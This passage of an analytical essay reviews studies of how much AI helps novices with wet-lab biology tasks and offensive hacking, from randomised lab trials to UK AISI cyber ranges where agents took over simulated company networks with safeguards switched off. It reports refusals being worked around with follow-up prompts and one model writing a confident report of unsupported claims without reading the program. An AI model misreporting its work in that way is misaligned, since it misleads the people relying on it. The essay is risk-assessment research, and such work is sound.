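Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio make a similar case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They divide laboratory know-how by how long it takes to acquire. They think a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Recognising common failures takes weeks to months, adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They conclude that people who rely on inexperience as a safeguard are treating easy and hard skills as one barrier.

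Their timings are based on experienced scientists' judgement rather than measurement, but the trial's results roughly fit them. In eight weeks, most participants learned to measure liquids and grow cells, but few completed the tasks that needed more planning and diagnosis. Researchers disagree about how much of the harder knowledge an attacker would need. Jia and colleagues say the simplest route to misuse takes only basic skills, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of the later stages of a weapons programme suggests that an attacker would need more. A trial of separate, harmless tasks can't show which view is right.

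The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. The trial made the work harder in other ways, because participants had only 156 hours and could not study the tasks outside the sessions, post questions on forums or ask a friend. METR acknowledges in its article that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

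### The Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos pilot was much smaller. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, a task that took about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

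After a second attempt, four of the five people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three out of five for the internet group, but it also says that one person in that group succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. The final difference between the groups is therefore either one person or two.

Experts also helped people who were stuck, for instance by suggesting how to word another question to the AI. The pilot is therefore a poor measure of what novices can do alone, because someone who can ask an expert does not have to check the AI's output themselves.

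The pilot is more useful for what its staff saw. While the staff were designing the study, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. A novice can catch that mistake by looking at the machine. A wrong piece of DNA is harder to notice because it looks much like the right one, and the novice may not find out for days. The red-button mistake seems to have stopped when the team switched to o1, but volunteers then complained that they had to search through long answers for what they needed.

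The paper argues that studies like this should focus on how AI helps or misleads people, because participants vary too much for tests of statistical significance to be worthwhile. I would not dismiss such tests, since it took a large randomised trial to show how mistaken the forecasts were. But the reanalysis of that trial supports part of the argument, because the notebooks explained more about the failures than the completion rates did.

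### Computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues, in the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger benefit for work done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, although the study presents it as a ratio of accuracy.

Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions, switching between working with AI and without it. Another 47 with a technical background did longer coding and design tasks, either with AI or without it. Most of them did only one task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

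On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI. Experts with the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which the study had expert scores. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't show that AI makes training unnecessary.

The advantage disappeared in one long virology task, where participants with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper behind the task, and they suspect this is why AI made no difference. If they are right, AI helps novices largely by finding and explaining the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, and the models refused some requests, so the result doesn't reliably test this explanation.

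Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, which may help explain why the models often scored higher alone. Some people were probably rejecting right answers, whereas in Active Site's trial many acted on wrong ones. Both mistakes come from the same lack of skill. Trusting the AI is a good policy only on questions it usually gets right, and a novice may not know which those are.

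One apparent exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Some participants had found questions from the test online, so the result may overstate how much the novices added to the model's performance.

AI also seemed to help people check their answers. Both groups were overconfident, but the internet group was more so. When completely sure of an answer, people in the internet group were right only about 35% of the time, compared with roughly 45% for the AI group. An automated review of the answers found that people with AI corrected major errors more often, though the size of that effect is very uncertain. AI can therefore do some of the checking for a novice, at least on written problems.

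### Why screen and bench results differ

Chance probably does not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because their intervals barely overlap. The low end of the interval from Zhang and colleagues implies that AI more than doubled accuracy, while the high end for Active Site's trial is 2.62. The comparison is rough, though, because the studies covered different tasks and people.

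Manual skill must be part of the explanation, because laboratory work requires it and an AI that only writes text cannot train it. But the DNA task went wrong mostly at a stage that people did on a computer, and the AI group did best, relative to the internet group, at cell culture, one of the most hands-on tasks. If manual skill were the whole explanation, both results should have been the opposite.

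I think a better explanation is that experts had already done some of the user's work in the screen tests. They had written the questions, chosen the relevant details and used the right technical words, so a novice could paste the question into a chatbot. In the laboratory, participants had to work out for themselves what the problem was and what information to give the model. Hong and colleagues make a similar point, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 handled poorly written prompts much worse than those of 2026.

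Newer tests suggest the difficulty remains. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the real records of 20 laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models already had the knowledge they needed.

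An expert can often supply a hint like that, but a novice usually cannot, so a model capable of giving the right answer may still fail to give it to the person who most needs it. However, the grading was based on one laboratory's actual decisions, so some other choices that would have worked may have lost marks.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives another reason for caution about older tests, which often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. Everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, so OpenAI built 100 routine tasks from raw data to cover more of these problems. Someone who learned from clean examples may not recognise a bad result in a blurred image.

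The comparison groups, which had only the internet, also performed very differently in the two studies. In the on-screen study they scored about 5%, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the laboratory study more than half of them completed the cell culture task. Many free videos show common laboratory work, while far fewer web pages answer an obscure exam question. AI will seem less useful for tasks that people can already learn well from the internet.

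The gap also appears among trained scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Trained scientists can judge AI's answers much better than students can, so the difficulty of checking cannot be the only reason. Experiments also take time that better advice cannot shorten, such as the time cells need to grow.

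### What newer models might change

No wet-lab trial with 2026 models seems to be public yet, so the evidence about them is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues found that these models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues were more doubtful. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

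They made those predictions before the reanalysis came out, and I would now guess higher. If wrong choices on a computer stopped many of the participants, and newer models choose correctly, then more people should reach the laboratory stage with a chance of success. They would still have to grow the cells and produce the virus to complete the core sequence, and only 18% of the AI group managed to produce the virus. Better advice would probably help with that too, but the reanalysis of the DNA task doesn't show by how much.

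Repeating the trial could change views of the danger. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the results and 0.2% after them. It would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without. So they expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to raise the risk less than fivefold, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles too.

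METR's article calls for trials about twice a year, but most new models would still not have their own trial. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model costs little once participants have been recruited. According to the article, the main shortage is skilled staff rather than money.

### People with some training

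Some critics of these trials think that novices are the wrong people to test. A person who has studied biology for a few years knows what to ask, notices many bad answers and can already do the basic work, so AI only has to fill particular gaps. Aum's Seiichi Endo and Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, both had training. If AI helps trained people before it helps novices, researchers who test only novices will notice the risk late.

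The objection relies on the argument about verification, because it assumes that people get more from AI when they can judge what it tells them. The ten-step model uses invented figures, but it illustrates how people in the middle could gain the most. When the AI improves from being right 70% of the time to 90%, someone who catches half of its errors, midway between the novice's 20% and the expert's 80%, sees their chance of finishing rise from 14% to 58%. That is a gain of 44 percentage points, compared with 38 for the novice and 36 for the expert. Experts gain less because they were already catching most of the errors.

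Active Site's trial provides little evidence either way. Prior experience of biology did not clearly change how much AI helped with cell culture, but the trial only accepted people with almost no laboratory practice. It therefore could not have detected a difference between novices and people with a doctoral student's practical experience.

There are far more novices than biologists, though, so a small chance of success for each violent novice could add up to more danger than a larger chance for a few violent specialists. This is a good reason to keep testing novices, but poor results among novices still aren't reassuring about anyone else.

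Trials with trained people would be harder to run. METR's article notes that such people are difficult to recruit and that success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure. Trained people also differ from one another much more than novices do, so a trial needs many of them for random assignment to produce similar groups. One way around this is to compare each person's results on one task with AI and a comparable task without it, with half of the participants starting with AI. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design for their ten participants without a scientific background, but no public wet-lab trial seems to have tried it with experts.

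## Trials with people in hacking exercises

Hacking exercises usually give a clear result straight away, which most laboratory work does not. In a capture-the-flag challenge, people attack a deliberately vulnerable system, and finding a hidden string (the flag) proves that they succeeded, so they don't need expertise to judge the result. If novices in the laboratory gained little from AI mainly because they couldn't tell good work from bad, novices should gain more in these exercises.

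### RAND's trial

RAND's trial for the UK's AI Security Institute gives only weak support to that prediction. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people below expert level worked on challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use leading models of 2025, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. All participants had eight hours. Those with AI used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the suggestions themselves.

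Three of the tests were complete attack chains, which run from the first step of an attack to its final goal. Completion rates for whole chains generally did not differ statistically significantly between people with and without AI. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains, so little can be learned about uplift from them, as with the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background.

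A gain of 18 percentage points would be important if it were real, but a trial of this size can't reliably distinguish it from chance. Suppose there were 40 novices in each group, and 40% finished without AI and 58% with it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. The trial therefore gives little reason to think AI is useless to novices, and only a weak reason to think it helps them more than it helps technical people.

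Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. They are also based only on people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than improving their work at every step. The pattern was similar in Active Site's trial, where more of the AI group got started and reached later steps. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a small case study, is consistent with this. It describes a computer science student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on competition challenges for almost a year. She valued the overview and structure it gave her, but had problems with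 trust and dependence. She also co-wrote the paper, so the study is an illustration rather than a test.

The onboarding pattern fits the argument about verification, because errors that a novice misses early add up over a long chain of steps. But the pattern would also appear if the later steps were harder, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Refusals and errors

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request at least once. Of those, 40% (about a fifth of all participants with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. RAND says the refusals made participants less efficient.

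A refusal can waste time or block progress, but even an unskilled user notices it immediately, so it doesn't leave a hidden mistake in the work as an error can. If refusals caused most of the small effect, the trial would be evidence about the models' safeguards and not about novices' ability to check answers.

Refusals can't fully explain why so few people in the AI group finished the harder chains. Half of the group met no refusals, and almost nobody in that half finished those chains either. Comparing the two halves more closely would not help much, because people who got further or asked more questions had more chances to meet a refusal.

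In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report a later test by the same team, in which newer models running as agents solved each of the challenges in under an hour. This test doesn't separate the causes either, because the models had improved and also no longer needed a person to carry out each step. Researchers have to read the conversations to find out how many bad answers people accept.

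### What competitors did with the AI's suggestions

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university competition with 17 newly written challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates. They could use several Claude models through a chat assistant that recorded what they did. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 people's conversations.

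Before the competition, most participants said they preferred to understand code or commands from an AI before running them, but they hardly ever stopped to check. Half of the time, a user had run the suggestion and sent back the output within 23 seconds. Users rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands after looking at them. Very experienced users behaved this way too. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought these users were doing little more than passing text between the AI and the computer.

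The competitors tested commands by running them instead of judging them first, which isn't necessarily careless. In software, running a command is often the quickest way to check it, and a bad command in an exercise wastes a few seconds. The need to check AI output limits how much AI helps unskilled attackers only if workarounds like this one fail.

However, participants could not learn everything they needed from the tests, because a command can run without errors even when the plan it belongs to will never work. On the harder challenges, people who knew little about hacking got stuck in what Tang and colleagues call "rabbit holes", trying one variation after another on a mistaken idea. They could tell that they hadn't found the flag, but not why. Experts did better partly because they told the AI what they suspected and picked out the results that mattered.

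The most common approach was to give the AI a whole challenge with a short instruction to solve it. Whether this worked depended heavily on the user. Participants with more experience of using AI for security challenges succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. The more experienced group also ran into fewer AI errors, and 91% of refusals occurred in conversations with people who had little or no such experience. Refusals and errors may therefore hold back unskilled people more than skilled ones.

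Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by asking people how many security challenges they had solved with AI. People who had solved more than five were probably better at both hacking and using AI, so the comparison can't separate the two skills.

People on the lowest-scoring teams often gave the AI the same challenge again without adding anything. This worked about 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks in general. Some of the difference must arise because people mainly repeat requests when a challenge is hard. But the result also fits the earlier point that some errors recur on every retry.

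Some beginners did well. Of the participants who knew little about hacking but had used AI for it before, 64% reached intermediate or high scores and 91% solved more than one challenge. The percentages imply a group of only 11 people. Of those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. One person came second among the complete beginners by asking the AI to explain things and then using the explanations in new requests, and said afterwards that the biggest obstacle had been not knowing what to ask.

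Tang and colleagues also had AI agents attempt the same challenges alone. The best of 12 combinations of agent and model earned 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. That combination used a model that the participants also had. The best result overstates how well the agents did overall, and the worst combination earned only 300 points. Still, most human teams did worse than a good agent working alone. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on biology questions.

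The agent's developers later returned to the five challenges it had failed and solved two more by giving it occasional guidance. In one case, the agent was stuck on a problem it couldn't fix from inside its own system, and a person with relevant experience redirected it with three brief messages. With these two challenges added, the score would have won the competition. The developers' task was easier because they knew which challenges had gone wrong, but the result still illustrates how a little expertise can help a lot when an agent is stuck.

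### Reading a program without running it

Reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, offers no quick test of whether an answer is right. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from EURECOM, Arizona State University and the University of Padua, examined this kind of work in 2024 and 2025 with models such as GPT-4o. Each of the 48 participants analyzed two programs of similar difficulty, with AI for one of them, chosen at random. They could read the programs but not run them, so they had to judge the AI's explanations by reading the code.

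The researchers graded each person's written explanation and divided the score by the time taken. AI roughly doubled this rate for novices, from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute in rounded figures, but raised it little for experts. With AI, novices showed no statistically detectable gap from the experts.

This is good evidence that AI can help less skilled people with difficult technical reading, but the novices already had two years of experience on average, compared with six for the experts. The two groups may also still have differed by an amount too small for a study this size to detect.

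AI was most useful for recognising standard algorithms, which have published descriptions. It named them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. On the rest of the code, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the terms used earlier, the AI was good at supplying explicit knowledge but no better than people at interpreting code written for one particular program.

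False alarms caused the most visible harm. When asked to look for security flaws, the AI sometimes described one that did not exist. Three participants included such a flaw in their final explanations, after spending more than three times the average time on the relevant code. People who used this feature more also tended to understand the program less. This correlation is weak evidence that the feature did harm, because participants used it only 34 times in total and those who were already confused may have been the most likely to try it.

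In the study by EURECOM, 20 of the 96 written explanations contained a misunderstanding, and ten of those came from people working without AI. The paper doesn't support a summary's claim that AI suggestions sent people after false leads in about 20% of sessions. All three invented flaws came from people with AI, so AI may have changed the kind of mistake people made more than the number.

EURECOM's summary also describes checking as a burden on experts, who often had to double-check or discard what the AI told them. It compares this with a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools from early 2025. If that is right, the need to check AI output can hold back skilled people too, and may be one reason they gained less.

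Earlier experience with AI made no measurable difference in this study, although it seemed to matter a lot in the live competition. This is probably because participants mostly used buttons with instructions the researchers had already written, and typed their own questions in only 75 of 1,517 uses. As with the biology questions on a screen, an expert had already decided how to ask.

The models in this study are now old. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine newer models the same two programs and let them work alone. The three best, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, understood the programs about as well as the ten best people had, and worked four to seven times faster. Weaker models sometimes failed in a way that would be hard for a novice to notice. In about a dozen runs, a model hardly looked at the program but still wrote a full report, filled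 with unsupported claims.

### Directing an agent

In a penetration test, security staff attack a network with its owner's permission, and no flag marks when they have finished. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, matched 40 people in pairs by experience and gave an AI agent to one member of each pair, chosen at random. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. Those with AI scored 66 on average, against 27 for those without, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the AI users got past the outer part of the network, compared with three of the others. The highest individual score, however, came from someone without AI.

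This is a far larger effect than RAND's. The AI was newer and could act by itself, and the researchers had chosen a model that rarely refused authorised work. The participants were probably more skilled too, since all 40 broke into the outer part of the network. Any of these differences might explain the larger effect, so the study doesn't show that a complete beginner would have gained as much.

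Expert reviewers rejected about 26% of the security findings that AI users submitted and about 19% of those from the other group. The AI users also submitted about three times as many findings, so the reviewers rejected 105 of theirs, compared with 27 from the other group. Some reports claimed more than the evidence supported, and one attributed a real weakness to the wrong machine. A company that pays for a test has to sort through all of these. An attacker needs only one way in, so a false finding wastes only the time they spend trying it.

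Yu and colleagues also separately surveyed people with penetration testing experience. About three quarters of those who used AI for it said they checked its output substantially before relying on it. The competitors in the study by Tang and colleagues had also expected to be careful, so these answers may reflect people's intentions more than their habits.

In the trial itself, people rarely corrected the agent. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions by participants, of which only 40 pointed out an error and almost half told the agent what to do next. When one participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, the participant told it to keep looking, and it eventually got much further into the network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. An AI's claim that something can't be done also needs checking, and a person with little experience has less reason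 to doubt it.

The same agent also made one attempt without a person. It scored 76, more than the average for people who used it, but never got beyond the outer part of the network. It kept finding more weaknesses in one place, whereas several participants had told their agents to move on. One run is too few to show what the agent could do alone, but it suggests that people helped more by choosing a direction than by catching mistakes.

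### The NeuroGrid competition

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a three-day competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Only the figures on speed support the conclusion in IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) that AI favours the strong.

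| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Among the best teams, AI teams had their smallest advantage in solving challenges and their largest advantage in speed. The speed figure for all teams is in doubt, because Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports AI teams were slightly slower on average.

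The gap in solve rates narrows partly because a human team that already solves most of the challenges has little room to solve more, though it can still get faster. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

None of these ratios measures uplift, because the teams chose whether to use AI. People who can set up an agent for a competition probably know more than the average entrant. The report also ranks teams by their competition results, not by their skill beforehand, so a low-ranking AI team is one that did badly despite having AI. If Hack The Box ranked the two kinds of team separately, the top 5% of AI teams was only six teams.

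Hack The Box argues that AI creates a "productivity illusion" among junior staff, who solve more problems but lack the knowledge to verify the answers. The competition didn't test this, because a team scored only if it found the right flag, whether or not its members understood the solution. The claim could still be true of ordinary security work, where nothing confirms the answer. But Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training and advises companies in its report to buy more of it, so the claim needs better evidence than the company provides.

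### Why the studies disagree about who gains most

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. On NeuroGrid's easiest challenges, 43% of AI teams and 19% of human teams succeeded. At the next difficulty level, the figures were 20% and 6%. The second gap is larger as a ratio but smaller in percentage points. A study that reports ratios will tend to find the largest benefits where people rarely succeed without AI, often among the weakest participants.

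Difficulty matters even when everyone uses the same measure. The invented figures from the earlier model illustrate this. In that model, a novice catches 20% of the AI's errors and an expert catches 80%. Suppose the AI improves from getting 70% of steps right to 90%.

| Length of the job | Novice's chance of success | Expert's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | Rises from 41% to 77% | Rises from 78% to 94% |
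| 10 steps | Rises from 5% to 43% | Rises from 44% to 80% |
| 30 steps | Rises from almost 0% to 8% | Rises from 8% to 52% |

The novice gains more on the short job, because the expert was already likely to succeed, but the expert gains far more on the long one, because the novice still misses too many errors to finish. On a long enough job, neither would gain noticeably. RAND's results seem to match the two ends of this range, since novices gained more than experts on the easiest chain and almost nobody succeeded on the harder ones.

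Who benefits most also depends on whether people use a chatbot or an agent. A chatbot's user has to run each command, decide which results to report and notice when the conversation has gone off course. Novices lack these skills, so a chatbot leaves much of the gap between them and experts in place. An agent reads the results itself, which removes most of that work and should help unskilled users most on tasks the agent can finish alone. On tasks where the agent gets stuck, the benefit goes to people who can tell that it is stuck and suggest another approach, as in the penetration tests and the live competition.

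Finally, the trials differ in who does the checking. A flag confirms success for novices and experts alike, so experts have no advantage in judging a finished answer, though they are still better at working out why an attempt failed. Participants in the reverse engineering study had no such confirmation, yet novices still gained more than experts. The AI was most accurate on standard algorithms, which experts could often recognise without help. A novice who accepted its answers about these would usually have been right. Checking mattered more when the AI reported security flaws, because those reports were less reliable and participants could not run the program to test them. A novice can therefore gain a lot without checking the AI's output on the parts of the job where the AI is reliable.

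## Tests of AI agents that check their own work

An AI agent that compiles and tests its own code can find many of its mistakes, at least those that show up when the code runs. The user does not have to run each suggestion and report what happened.

Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of names alphabetically. The agent writes the program and passes it to a compiler, software that turns code into a form the computer can run. If the code breaks the rules of the programming language, the compiler rejects it and usually identifies the faulty line, which the agent fixes before trying again. Once the code compiles, the agent runs it, and if it crashes, the agent can read the error message. Finally, the agent compares the output with the request. Only this last check would catch a program that printed the names in their original order, because that program would compile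 and run without any error message.

| Stage | A pass confirms that | The program may still |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | The code follows the rules of the language | Crash when it runs |
| Running | The program finished without crashing | Produce the wrong result |
| Testing the result | The intended effect occurred in the cases tested | Fail in other cases or have unwanted side effects |

The first two stages work for any program, because neither depends on what the user wants. The third needs a definition of success. Alphabetical order is easy to define, and in a capture-the-flag challenge, success means finding the flag. If nobody supplies a definition, the agent has to write its own test. An agent that has misunderstood the request may then build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test.

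Checking still takes time and computing that the user must pay for, but the agent does the checking, so the user no longer needs the skill to interpret an error message.

### RAND's challenges, repeated with agents

In RAND's trial with people, almost nobody finished the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models current in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, and the computing for the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process hung.

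The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do work that was beyond non-experts in 2025. That is probably right for these challenges, although the re-test did not have novices run the agent. Someone who knows the field can ask for the right thing even without using jargon, but a novice may not know what to ask for, or whether a silent program has hung or is still working. These obstacles are much smaller than the ones that stopped people in the trial, and a chatbot could help with most of them, including the installation.

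One model also continued a different model's work on the same system, which saved it time and money. Some of the reported times and costs may therefore be too low for an agent starting from nothing. Sperisen and colleagues warn that an organisation that only partly cleans up after a break-in may give the next agent a head start.

The result matters most for known flaws. To exploit even these, unskilled attackers used to need a tool that a better programmer had written, but an agent can write and run one on demand. The researchers therefore think that unskilled people will very soon be able to break into many systems whose owners have not installed the available fixes, if they can't already. The targets in the challenges were passive, though, and the researchers want future tests to include defenders who can notice an attack and respond.

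### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been looking for harder tests than these for some time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised capture-the-flag challenges as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI moved to cyber ranges, simulated networks that it designs itself.

One of these, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model from Anthropic, was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

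If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would have to get each one right about 96% of the time, after its own corrections, to finish even 30% of its attempts. An attacker who can start again and see when an attempt has worked needs only one success.

Long runs like these use a lot of computing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes attempts on The Last Ones with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The software condenses the agent's earlier record so that the agent can keep working. The paper scores progress through nine milestones, so a model that doesn't finish can still show improvement. The Decoder reports that newer models complete more of the attack than older ones on the same budget. A user can therefore pay for longer attempts, and getting a given distance into the network costs less with newer models.

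The Last Ones was easier than many real targets. AISI said that it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network separated corporate, management and research systems and ran automated protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no attack route planted by its designers. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research systems, but not how to do it.

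AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs and the typical time and cost.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
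| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded all twelve times, but it may not always succeed, since a model with an 80% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. Even an 80% success rate would be more than enough for most attackers.

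How the agents worked matters at least as much as their score. They formed hypotheses about the systems they were attacking, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. In the trials with people, novices struggled with diagnosis, while experts could do it. On Zero Energy, the newer models seem to have done much of the diagnosis themselves, unlike the failed agents that Wang and colleagues studied. This is strong evidence against the fifth premise for this kind of work.

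GPT-5.6 Sol could also run its code and read the results, but it still failed every time, so automatic feedback was not enough by itself. A failed test helps an agent only if the agent can work out what to try next.

OpenAI rates its models by how much damage they could help to do. Its "Critical" level for hacking is relevant to unskilled users because a model can reach it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when the user supplies only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at its launch in November. According to Constantin, AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models qualify.

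### The conditions of the test

AISI confirms that the models had their safeguards switched off and says the results do not reflect how they perform with safeguards on, as they are for the public. OpenAI reports that in its tests of requests for forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attack involves many requests, so these percentages don't translate directly into the chance of stopping an attack.

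Safeguards may keep a novice from getting this performance from a public model, but this barrier is separate from the difficulty of checking output. It depends on the company's decisions and on how well the safeguards work. A novice who obtained an equally capable model without safeguards would not need any more skill to judge its output.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports the other test conditions, taken from the Institute's technical report. Nobody was watching the network, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one set of Windows security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked fixes issued from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow, since a criminal who wanted to steal data or demand a ransom would have had more to do after gaining control.

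A misconfigured router also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They may have been able to break into those machines too, but Zero Energy didn't test this.

Other differences from a real company could have made the task harder or easier. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. It had no real users to trick and no forgotten old systems to exploit, so it lacked some of the easier openings that real attackers often use. AISI also says a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could have improved the results.

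*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models for security risks, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against any that were fully hardened. The same model beat Zero Energy in every run it finished. The results may differ because Irregular uses a stricter definition of "hardened", because of the misconfigured router and missing protections in Zero Energy, or because the two tests gave the model different amounts of time. Whatever the reason, Zero Energy is better evidence about ordinary company networks with decent security than about the best-protected ones.

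AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Its result is still relevant to unskilled attackers, because someone who can hand the whole job to an agent doesn't need the skills for the parts it completes. They would still have to get access to a capable model, choose a target and use whatever the agent obtained.

The NCSC responded the day the results came out. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh writes that frontier AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the post calls the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The post advises organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and install security fixes faster. These measures leave fewer openings for both skilled and unskilled attackers.

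### False findings on a live network

An agent on Zero Energy either controlled the research systems or did not, but in most security testing the agent has to decide for itself whether it has found a real weakness. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested this on a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The Stanford-led team compared ten professionals with several existing agents and with its own agent system, ARTEMIS, which it ran in two versions with different models.

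The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 findings it submitted (82%) were valid, compared with six of 11 (55%) for the other version. The professionals submitted 71 findings in total, of which 69 (97%) were valid.

ARTEMIS already had a component that checked whether each finding was relevant and reproducible, so these errors remained after it had checked its own work. The difference between the two versions suggests that a better choice of models reduces false findings, although 11 findings each is a small sample. Both versions used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

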